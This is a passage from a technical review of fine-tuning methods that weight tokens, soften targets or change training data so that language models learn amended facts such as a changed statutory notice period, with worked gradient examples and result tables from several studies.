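| ASFT | .509 | .486 | .645 |
| PriFT-prob | .644 | .670 | .845 |
| PriFT-mass | .601 | .595 | .603 |
| Rho-1 | .595 | .675 | .948 |
| EKSFT | .693 | .670 | .665 |
| Class-balanced | .760 | .748 | .983 |

EKSFT scored higher on the answers than uniform training did with both models, possibly because it drops many citation tokens. An even choice between "Yes" and "No" has an entropy of 0.69, while a digit that could equally be any of ten has an entropy of 2.30. Dropping the most uncertain tokens would therefore remove section numbers before it removed answers, which would also explain the low citation score.

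On NC-Real, where the new value contradicts what the model had already learned, all of these methods did much worse than uniform training. In Llama, the new values had an average log-probability of −0.61 after uniform training, compared with −2.31 after EKSFT, −3.71 after Rho-1, −7.70 after PriFT-prob and −12.49 after PriFT-mass.

Liu, Sun and colleagues designed EKSFT to prepare models for reinforcement learning, not to teach them changed facts. They argue that fine-tuning at that stage should activate existing abilities "rather than memorizing specific content", whereas someone teaching a model an amended law wants it to memorise the specific change.

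### Confident conflicts

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, weight tokens by the model's uncertainty (entropy) instead of by the probability of the correct token. They were looking for the cause of forgetting, the loss of general skills during fine-tuning, and suspected tokens with both low probability and low entropy. On these tokens, which they call "confident conflicts", the model confidently predicts something other than the training text.

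A changed fact often fits this pattern. Suppose the model gives the old "1" a probability of 0.95, the new "3" 0.01 and each of the other eight digits 0.005. The entropy is 0.31, and Diao and colleagues count anything up to 0.5 as low.

Their method, EAFT, multiplies each token's loss by

$$\tilde H_t = \frac{H_t^{\text{top-20}}}{\ln 20}$$

which is the entropy over the 20 most likely tokens, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The new "3" gets a weight of 0.10. A digit for which all ten options are equally likely gets 0.77. Under the usual loss these two have almost the same pull, 0.99 and 0.90, but under EAFT the changed digit pulls only about a seventh as hard as the open one.

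EAFT suppresses the fact less than DFT does, because it also reduces the weight of tokens that the model predicts confidently and correctly. The changed digit still has more than 100 times as much influence on training as an unchanged token with a probability of 0.98. Other tokens outweigh the fact mainly in text that could be worded differently in many places.

There is good evidence that giving less weight to tokens that conflict with the model's confident predictions protects its other skills. In a pilot experiment, Diao and colleagues dropped the tokens that were in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, which nearly eliminated forgetting. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics. Its average score on three general tests fell from 81.1 to 80.1 with EAFT and to 76.5 when all tokens were weighted equally. The two methods did equally well on mathematics.

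Their explanation is that the gradient is very large when the model confidently predicts a different token from the one in the text. But for a given probability of the correct token, the model's confidence in a single wrong token can lengthen the gradient at the logits by at most 41%. If training on these tokens does special damage, the more likely reason is that it has to change something the model has stored, and other knowledge may depend on the same weights.

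This protection also makes facts harder to change. The loss on low-entropy tokens fell towards zero in uniform training but stayed roughly constant under EAFT, so the model largely kept its old predictions on those tokens. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that their method would hinder "correcting outdated facts". Heimann and Jacob did not include EAFT in their comparison, so the size of this effect on new facts is unknown.

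### When the model's expectations are right

ProFit goes further than DFT and trains only on tokens whose current probability is above a threshold. This rule skips an amended digit, but it can work well for general skills. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 examples, it averaged 52.3% with ProFit and 41.4% with uniform fine-tuning on five tests of reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. For Llama 3.1-8B, the difference was only 0.3 points.

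These successes make sense if a text contains one of many valid solutions to a problem, because a model that can already solve the problem gains little from copying the exact wording.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, studied when this reasoning holds. They used a family of losses that contains both the usual one and, in its effect on the gradient, DFT:

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1-p^\alpha}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{pull} = p^\alpha(1-p)$$

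This becomes the usual loss as $\alpha$ approaches 0 and gives the pull of DFT at $\alpha = 1$. The pull is largest at $p = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$, so a higher $\alpha$ concentrates training on tokens to which the model already assigns high probability.

Which loss did better depended on how well the model could predict the training texts beforehand:

| Task and model | Average probability before training | Usual loss | $\alpha = 1$ |
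|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Medical questions, Llama 3.1-8B | about 0.5 | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Words drawn in text characters, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2% | 0.0% |

In the last task, the model has to read words drawn with keyboard characters, a format it had hardly seen before. With $\alpha = 1$, it solved none of the puzzles. In a separate test of different values on this task, $\alpha = 0.1$ worked best. At that setting, a fact token with a probability of 0.01 would still have a pull of 0.62.

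Li and colleagues suggest measuring the average probability of one's own training texts and choosing the loss accordingly. For an amended law, this test can lead to the wrong choice. If the new digits have probability 0.01 and the other 98 tokens have probability 0.98, the average is 0.96, even higher than for mathematics. The test would favor $\alpha = 1$ because the average mostly reflects the unchanged wording, but the new fact is as unfamiliar to the model as the puzzles.

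### Giving hard tokens more weight

If favouring likely tokens suppresses the fact, an obvious alternative is to favour unlikely ones. Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues (2017) developed for detecting objects in images, does this:

$$\ell^{\text{focal}} = -(1-p)^\gamma \log p$$

Differentiating gives a pull of

$$(1-p)^\gamma\,\big[(1-p) - \gamma\, p \log p\big]$$

With $\gamma = 2$, the new digit has a pull of 1.06, while the pull of an unchanged token predicted with probability 0.98 drops to 0.00002. The 98 unchanged tokens combined then have very little pull compared with the new digit.

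But a hard token may not be a fact. In the statute example, 90 unchanged tokens have a probability of 0.999 and the other eight, such as section numbers, have 0.1. Under focal loss, each of those eight has a pull of 1.10, slightly more than a new digit has. The fact's share of the summed pull is 19%, compared with 21% under the usual loss. Focal loss removes the competition from easy tokens, which was already negligible here, but not the competition from the eight hard ones.

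Heimann and Jacob reject focal loss because raising the weight of hard tokens is "the opposite of what we need". Their objection fits Housing-QA, where the answer is close to a coin toss and parts of the citation may be much harder to guess. It fits NC-Real less well, because the new values are very hard for the untuned model to predict. Focal loss would probably give those values more weight at first, though it would also give more weight to difficult legal wording. They don't list focal loss among their baselines, so this is a prediction.

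### Keeping hard tokens but taking smaller steps

Prashant and colleagues leave the token weights alone and change the learning rate instead. Their method, FINCH, uses smaller steps when the recent average loss $\bar L$ is high:

$$\eta = \min\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar L + \varepsilon}},\; \eta_{\max}\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The rule comes from a bound on forgetting. The length of the gradient grows no faster than $\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the loss of the current batch, so to a first approximation, one step can raise the loss on old tasks by at most a constant times $\eta\sqrt{L}$. Dividing the learning rate $\eta$ by $\sqrt{L}$ keeps this limit the same throughout training.

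On the facts about invented authors, FINCH learned as much as uniform training and forgot much less:

| Training, Qwen3-4B | Accuracy on new facts | Average change on four general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 0 |
| Uniform | 83.5% | −9.6 |
| Uniform, small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 |
| DFT | 55.8% | −1.1 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 |

These measurements are more convincing than the bound, which assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, which largely cancels the effect of the gradient's length on the step size. The comparison with a small fixed rate also suggests the timing of the steps matters, not just their size.

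FINCH's main advantage for a small factual change is that it scales all tokens in a batch equally, so a new digit keeps its share of the gradient. Unlike common schedules, FINCH also tends to raise the learning rate late in training, when the fact's share is largest.

However, the average loss is a poor measure of how strongly the new fact contradicts the model. If the unchanged tokens of the Florida paragraph have a probability of 0.98 and the new digits 0.01, the average loss is 0.11, compared with 0.44 if the unchanged tokens have a probability of 0.7. FINCH would take steps twice as large in the more familiar text, although the new digits contradict the model just as strongly in both cases. The larger steps should help the model learn the amendment, but they give less protection against the damage that confident conflicts may cause. The results on invented authors don't test this, because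 the model had no old facts about them to overturn.

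## Can different targets or different data do what weighting does?

Token weights change how much each prediction counts, but the target still gives the next token of the text a probability of 1. Other methods change the target, the text or the set of texts. One of the best-known softer targets is mostly a token weight in another form.

### Softer targets and a stopping rule

Knowledge editing often trains a model on a single statement until the model gives it a probability close to 1. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama 2 this way with LoRA, the loss on rephrased questions about the fact kept falling. The loss on questions that required reasoning from the fact fell at first, then rose well above its starting value. They attribute the rise to overtraining on tokens that the model already predicted well.

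Their method, OVERTONE, replaces the one-hot target with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{tar}} = \lambda\, e_y + (1-\lambda)\,\tilde p$$

Here $e_y$ is the one-hot target and $\tilde p$ is the model's current prediction with very unlikely tokens removed. If the correct token is not the most probable one in this mixture, OVERTONE uses the one-hot target instead. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.3 and the model gives the old digit "1" a probability of 0.95 and the new digit "3" a probability of 0.01. The mixture would give "1" about 0.67 and "3" about 0.31, so OVERTONE would train on the one-hot target for "3" until "3" became the most probable token in the mixture.

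The loss for each token is

$$\ell = \max\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{tar}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta),\; \varepsilon\big)$$

Once the KL divergence between the target and the model's prediction is below $\varepsilon$, the loss is constant and the token has no gradient. Training on that token resumes only if the divergence rises above $\varepsilon$ again. In the Florida paragraph, most of the unchanged tokens would stop contributing to the gradient almost immediately, but unlike with masking, their predictions would still be protected from getting much worse.

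Without the filter on unlikely tokens, and with the target held fixed during each step, the gradient of the mixed loss at the logits is

$$p - \lambda e_y - (1-\lambda)p = \lambda\,(p - e_y)$$

This is the usual gradient multiplied by $\lambda$. The unfiltered method therefore gives each token a weight of 1, $\lambda$ or 0, depending on how far the model has learned it. Liu and colleagues' results for LoRA on Llama 2 show how much each part contributes, in percent:

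| Training | States the new fact | Answers rephrased questions | Reasons from the fact | Keeps unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 100 | 100 | 23.3 | 30.4 |
| OVERTONE | 100 | 94.3 | 61.2 | 87.2 |
| Without the filter | 100 | 83.9 | 58.2 | 90.4 |
| Without the stopping rule | 100 | 99.8 | 26.6 | 41.1 |
| Always using the mixture | 95.4 | 86.5 | 57.9 | 90.1 |

The unfiltered version keeps over 90% of the reasoning gain, so adaptive token weights could achieve most of what the softer targets do. The stopping rule has the largest effect.

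The large gain also reflects a poor starting point. With FT-M, which trains only one selected layer, reasoning improved from 54.3% to 57.1%. ROME, an older editing method, reached 55.7% without OVERTONE.

The stopping rule can end training on a changed fact before the model prefers the new version. For example, if the new digit "3" and the old digit "1" are the only candidates, $\lambda$ is 0.3 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, training on "3" stops at a probability of about 0.48, when "1" is still more likely. Liu and colleagues evidently chose better settings, since their edited models almost always stated the new fact. The rule also doesn't reduce the gradient from surrounding tokens that are hard to predict, such as section numbers.

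### Holding the surrounding words in place

Anchoring, which trains on the fact tokens and penalizes changed predictions elsewhere, uses a KL divergence too. Heimann and Jacob write its loss as

$$L = \overline{\text{CE}}_{\text{fact}} + \lambda\, \overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})_{\text{surrounding}}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and the bars stand for averages over spans. At the first step the two models are identical, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero, and the whole gradient comes from the fact. The penalty takes effect only when learning the fact has disturbed other predictions.

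The best penalty strength depends on the data, so Heimann and Jacob recommend no single value. On Housing-QA, the AUC for the answers was .761 without a penalty, .770 with span balancing, and .791 with a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$. On NC-Real, which contains statutes with invented values, the overwrite rate was highest without a penalty and fell as the penalty grew. On RealVal, which corrects the model's own mistakes, 0.1 was again the best penalty strength, but class balancing alone did better.

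Applying the penalty to every token avoids having to mark the fact, but it also penalizes moving away from the old number. If "3" starts with a probability of 0.01 and "1" is the only alternative, the combined loss at that position is lowest when "3" has a probability of 0.996 for a penalty weight of 0.1, or 0.28 for a weight of 1. A light penalty would barely hinder the change, while a heavy one would leave the old number more likely than the new one.

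Heimann and Jacob also tried a version that uses the original model's confidence to decide which tokens to hold in place. Tokens the original model predicted well get a strong penalty and a reduced training loss, while improbable tokens get almost no penalty and the full loss. This suits a changed fact in a familiar text. On NC-Real, Qwen's overwrite rate was .929, between uniform training (.909) and balancing (.954).

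To check whether this rule's direction mattered, they reversed it, so that the penalty was strongest on improbable tokens. On NC-Real, the new values had an average log-probability of −5.58 in Llama under the reversed rule, compared with −0.68 under the original. But on Housing-QA, the reversed rule did slightly better with both models. This makes sense, since Heimann and Jacob chose questions that the model was uncertain about, so its confidence is a poor guide to which tokens are the answers.

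### Text that the model writes after seeing the fact

Instead of protecting the model from unfamiliar wording, one can let the model write the training text. *MIXSD* (2026) presents a method that does this with two versions of the prompt. One contains only the question $x$, and the other, $x^+$, also contains the correct answer. The original model then writes a response token by token:

$$y_t \sim \begin{cases} p(\cdot \mid x^+, y_{<t}) & \text{with probability } 1-\lambda \\ p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) & \text{with probability } \lambda \end{cases}$$

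Both options continue the same text. The model then trains on this text with the usual loss, seeing only $x$.

The gradient shows why this reduces the training effort spent on incidental wording. Let $p$ be the model's prediction without the answer and $p^+$ its prediction with the answer in the prompt. Before the first update, the average gradient at the logits is

$$p - \big[(1-\lambda)\,p^+ + \lambda\, p\big] = (1-\lambda)\,(p - p^+)$$

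If giving the model the answer doesn't change its prediction at some position, the average gradient there is zero. The method therefore concentrates the consistent part of the training signal on words that depend on the new fact, without anyone marking them. Individual samples still add noise, as they do whenever a model is trained on text it wrote itself.

*MIXSD* measures the effect by counting tokens to which the original model gives a probability below about 1 in 3,000 (a loss above 8). In its fact datasets, these made up 27% to 42% of the tokens in the usual training answers but 4% to 8% of those in the mixed texts at $\lambda = 0.3$.

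Its main test teaches Qwen3 models facts about invented people, places and organizations. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model, in percent, are:

| Training | Recall of the trained facts | Average on five general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 72.2 |
| Uniform, usual answers | 100 | 46.1 |
| Mixed, $\lambda = 0$ | 100 | 66.7 |
| Mixed, $\lambda = 0.3$ | 99 | 70.0 |
| Mixed, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 97 | 72.4 |
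| Mixed, $\lambda = 0.7$ | 73 | 70.8 |

Uniform training already taught every fact, so mixing can't improve recall here, but it does make the model forget much less. Forgetting under uniform training could be severe. After training on a larger set of invented facts, the 1.7-billion-parameter model often answered unrelated exam questions with names from the training set.

$\lambda$ must be chosen more carefully when a fact replaces an old one. Suppose the model gives the new digit, "3", a probability of 0.95 and the old digit, "1", 0.03 when the amendment is in its context, and 0.01 and 0.95 when it isn't. At $\lambda = 0.3$, 67% of the sampled first digits are "3" and 31% are "1". At $\lambda = 0.5$, the old digit is slightly more common than the new one, so training on many samples would leave the model more likely to produce the old digit. Invented facts avoid this problem because the model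 has no single old answer, and its wrong answers are more spread out.

*MIXSD* includes one test of this kind, on MQuAKE, a dataset that overwrites existing facts. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the models learned the changes about as well as with uniform training, and the two larger models kept more than 90% of their general performance. With uniform training, the average score on general tests fell to between 7.8% and 39.4% across the three model sizes.

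The method requires a model that can use an answer in its prompt. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model and $\lambda = 0$, the general average was 8.6%, even lower than after uniform training (14.3%). Rewritten text is also a poor choice if the model has to learn a statute's exact wording. It suits someone who wants correct answers about the notice period and doesn't mind how the model phrases them.

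### Losses that compare the new text with the old

None of these losses uses the old statute directly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) can, because it trains on pairs of a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. Let $r(y)$ be the amount by which DPO training has raised the log-probability of a response $y$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y^+) - r(y^-)\,]\big)$$

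where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. With the new Florida paragraph as $y^+$ and the old one as $y^-$, this seems ideal for a small change. The 60 tokens before the number are the same in both texts and follow the same words, so their gradients cancel exactly. At the first digit, the predictions cancel too, and what remains is

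$$(e_{\text{"3"}} - p) - (e_{\text{"1"}} - p) = e_{\text{"3"}} - e_{\text{"1"}}$$

The loss pushes "3" up and "1" down with equal strength, and the shared words before them don't interfere.

The trouble starts after the number. The remaining 38 tokens are the same in both texts, but they follow "30" in one and "15" in the other, so their gradients no longer cancel exactly. Suppose a shared word has a probability of $p^+$ after the new number and $p^-$ after the old one. If the model processes the two contexts in nearly the same way, the net push on that word is

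$$(1 - p^+) - (1 - p^-) = p^- - p^+$$

When a word is more probable in the new text than in the old one, the net push on it is negative, so DPO makes the correct word less likely. If each of the 38 words has a probability of 0.98 in the new text and 0.95 in the old one, the downward pushes add up to 1.14, slightly more than the upward push of 1 on "3".

DPO also doesn't require the new text to become more probable. If the log-probability of the new paragraph falls by 2 and that of the old one falls by 5, the loss decreases. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) cites Pal and colleagues (2024) and two later studies for evidence that the preferred response can become less probable during DPO, especially when the two responses differ in only a few tokens.

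For an amended law, the effect may be weaker at first. A model that has memorized the old statute may assign the later words a higher probability after "15" than after "30", in which case the net effect of training is to raise their probability. The net effect could turn negative as the model learns the new version.

Earlier remedies for the falling probability include an extra loss term for the preferred response and a filter that removes pairs with similar internal representations. The filter would probably discard the Florida pair. Dutulescu and colleagues instead reduce the penalty on rejected tokens whose gradients point in the same direction as those of preferred responses. Their formula gives each rejected token a weight between 0.27 and 0.73. Shared words keep a weight of 1 in the preferred text, so the net effect is to raise their probability if their weight in the rejected text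 is low enough. With the probabilities of 0.98 and 0.95 above, that weight would have to be below 0.4. The method beat DPO by an average of 0.97 points on eleven general benchmarks, which don't measure how well a model learns small factual changes.

Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, tested whether DPO helps a model learn changed facts. They trained the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on 10,000 false statements from CounterFact, such as that TextEdit is a product of Nintendo, and used the true answer as the rejected response. Adding the DPO loss to an already successful form of fine-tuning lowered the overall score from 86.5 to 85.5.

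This is not very surprising, because the usual loss already pushes down an old answer the model is confident in almost as hard as it pushes up the new one. The test also left little room for improvement, since 98.8% of the new answers already had a higher probability than the old ones before DPO was added.

Results are more favourable in grammar correction. In *Edit-Wise Preference Optimization for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), Liang, Yang and colleagues sampled several corrections from a fine-tuned model and used the one furthest from the reference as the rejected response. They then gave extra weight to the tokens where that response and the reference differed. For Llama 2, the best weights were 8 for the first token of each edit, 4 for its other tokens and 1 for everything else.

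The extra weight on the first token of each edit, such as the "3" in "30", is based on a small experiment. In the experiment, correcting only that token in the rejected responses and letting the model write the rest gave results 5.2 and 6.7 points better on two datasets than correcting the token and leaving the following text unchanged.

On BEA-19, a standard English test set, Llama 2 scored 72.3 after fine-tuning, 72.6 after ordinary DPO and 74.8 with the weighted version. The score combines precision and recall, with more emphasis on precision. The weights account for about 1.7 points of the gain, and the rest comes from a margin that the preferred response must exceed. The model gained mainly by making fewer unnecessary changes (1,111, compared with 1,441 after fine-tuning), and its recall fell slightly, so the result does not show that the model learned more of the corrections.

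Liang and colleagues also tried using the learner's uncorrected sentence as the rejected response, which is the pairing most like an old and a new statute. The score dropped to 37.7 because the model began to change sentences that needed no correction. A model trained on many pairs of old and new laws might similarly learn to avoid "15 days" in provisions that still require it. Gangadhar and Stratos found a small change in that direction, with DPO lowering the score for preserving neighbouring facts from 72.0 to 70.1.

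### Varied texts and unchanged facts

The same experiments show the effect of adding data. Gangadhar and Stratos started with ordinary fine-tuning on the statements, then trained only on the new answer in each one, and then added two kinds of text to the training data. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of three measures: stating the new fact, stating it after a reworded prompt, and preserving other facts.

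| Training | Overall, ZsRE | Overall, CounterFact | Reworded prompts, CounterFact | Other facts, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole statement | 44.8 | 52.8 | 58.5 | 36.8 |
| New answer only | 58.3 | 54.3 | 62.1 | 34.7 |
| With varied prompts | 56.1 | 63.7 | 92.5 | 38.0 |
| With unedited facts too | 62.0 | 86.5 | 93.6 | 72.0 |

On ZsRE, a set of factual questions and answers, masking everything in the statement except the answer brought most of the improvement. On CounterFact, masking added 1.5 points, while the extra data added 32.2. Masking and data seem to solve different problems. Masking concentrates training on the answer, varied prompts help the model produce it in new contexts, and unedited facts stop the change from spreading to other facts.

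Gangadhar and Stratos made the varied prompts by having the model write some random words and putting them in front of the original prompt, so the results were not true paraphrases. One training text begins "The present invention relates" and then states a person's native language. For each changed fact, they added 15 such prompts and 20 facts that should stay the same, which increased the training set from 10,000 to 360,000 statements.

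This additional data made the model's free text much more repetitive, and its fluency score fell from 622 before training to 352. Mixing in ordinary Wikipedia text at a tenth of the loss weight raised the fluency score to 609 and lowered the overall editing score only from 86.5 to 84.8.

Paraphrases don't necessarily increase a fact's share of the loss. If each new version of the Florida paragraph also has 98 surrounding tokens, the two digits still have a 2% share. But only the wording changes between versions, so the fact provides the more consistent signal, and the model can't rely on one exact sentence to recall it.

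Heimann and Jacob consider this kind of variety the most promising way to improve free generation. When they forced the citations in a model's answers into a valid format, the score was .560, compared with .580 for ordinary generation, so bad formatting was not the problem. They conclude that the model had not learned the facts well enough and, following earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, recommend more paraphrases and formats. They did not test this recommendation. A valid format alone would also not help a model choose between two real citations.

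### Making the context less helpful

In a long document, earlier sentences make later facts easier to predict. Wu and colleagues measured this effect on passages of new facts before any training. The loss fell steadily towards the end of the passages, even when they shuffled the sentences, so the later facts were not inherently easier to predict.

Their remedy, FOVEATED, uses the way a language model keeps track of word order. In each attention layer, a token compares its own vector (the query) with vectors from earlier tokens (the keys), after a rotation that depends on position. FOVEATED treats the prompt and each earlier sentence as a block, draws a random shift for each block and applies it to the keys:

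$$\tilde k_s = e^{i d_s \Theta} k_s$$

Here $k_s$ is the rotated key at position $s$, $d_s$ is the shift and $\Theta$ contains the rotation speeds. The sentence the model is currently learning stays in place. The shifts change at every training step and are not used after training.

Shifting the context changes the gradient without changing any token's loss weight. If a fact token has a probability of 0.5 in the normal context and 0.2 in a shifted one, the size of the gradient on its logit, which is one minus the probability, rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Initial losses were consistently higher in the shifted contexts across the passages.

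With LoRA on Llama 3.1, the share of answers containing the complete key phrase rose from 43.8% to 56.8% on one of the three test sets. Even so, recall of single facts remained far below recall of whole passages. In one example, the passage said a man joined the local council at 25. The ordinary edited model answered 35, while the model trained with the shifts answered correctly.

An ablation with FT-M, on a small subset of one test set, suggests that the shifts themselves matter. The score for single facts was 20.8 with ordinary editing, 21.0 with the new sentence-by-sentence objective but no shifts, and 25.1 with the shifts added. However, shifted text still contains all its words, so if a statute mentions "30 days" twice, the model may still copy the second mention from the first.

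### The replay control

Heimann and Jacob also tested whether changing the amount of data can replace changing the weights. In Housing-QA, they masked most of the citations, so that citations made up 30.7% of the trained tokens, close to their 33.3% share under class balancing. They call this replay, although the term usually means mixing old training data into new, and here the added examples come from the same dataset.

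| Training on Housing-QA, Qwen | Citations' share | Answers (AUC) | Trained citations | Untrained citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 81.4% | .652 | .988 | .583 |
| Class-balanced | 33.3% | .760 | .983 | .600 |
| Replay, same citations each epoch | 30.7% | .690 | .797 | .783 |
| Replay, different citations each epoch | 30.3% | .571 | .871 | .783 |

When every epoch used the same citations, the model trained on only 59 of the 1,176. This poor coverage does not seem to explain the lower AUC, because training on about six times as many citations reduced it further, almost to the untrained level of .560.

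In Heimann and Jacob's earlier weighting experiments, the citations' share of the loss closely predicted the AUC. By that pattern, both replay runs should have reached about .76, but they didn't, so the overall share can't be the whole explanation. Balancing gives every citation a small weight throughout training, while replay alternates between giving citations full weight and giving them none. That alternation may make learning less stable, but it doesn't readily explain why better coverage made the answers worse.

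Replay preserved existing knowledge better. It was the only method in this table that raised the score for untrained citations above its original value of .752. Someone who cares more about keeping old abilities than about learning every new answer might reasonably prefer it.

### Facts that a model can state but not use

A model can learn the new notice period and still apply the old one. Suppose a tenant gives notice on 10 June to leave at the end of the month. That is 20 days' notice, which was enough under the old Florida rule but is too short under the new one. A model might correctly give the notice period as 30 days but still answer that the tenant can leave on 30 June.

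In Liu and colleagues' results on MQuAKE, Llama 2 with LoRA reproduced every edited fact. It correctly answered 95% of the questions that needed one step of reasoning, but only 39% of those that needed two. OVERTONE raised the two-step figure to 48% and lowered the one-step figure to 93%.

Token weights have the same limit. They can make "30" more likely after the words of the statute, but no term in the loss covers the comparison between 20 days and 30. Giving the digits more weight could make the model's reasoning worse, since Liu and colleagues saw the loss on reasoning questions rise as training on a single fact continued. Heimann and Jacob test new facts only by asking for the trained value or answer, so they do not measure whether balanced training helps a model apply what it has learned. Worked cases in the training set, such as a dispute over a notice given on 10 June, would at least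 include the comparison among the tokens that the model learns to predict.
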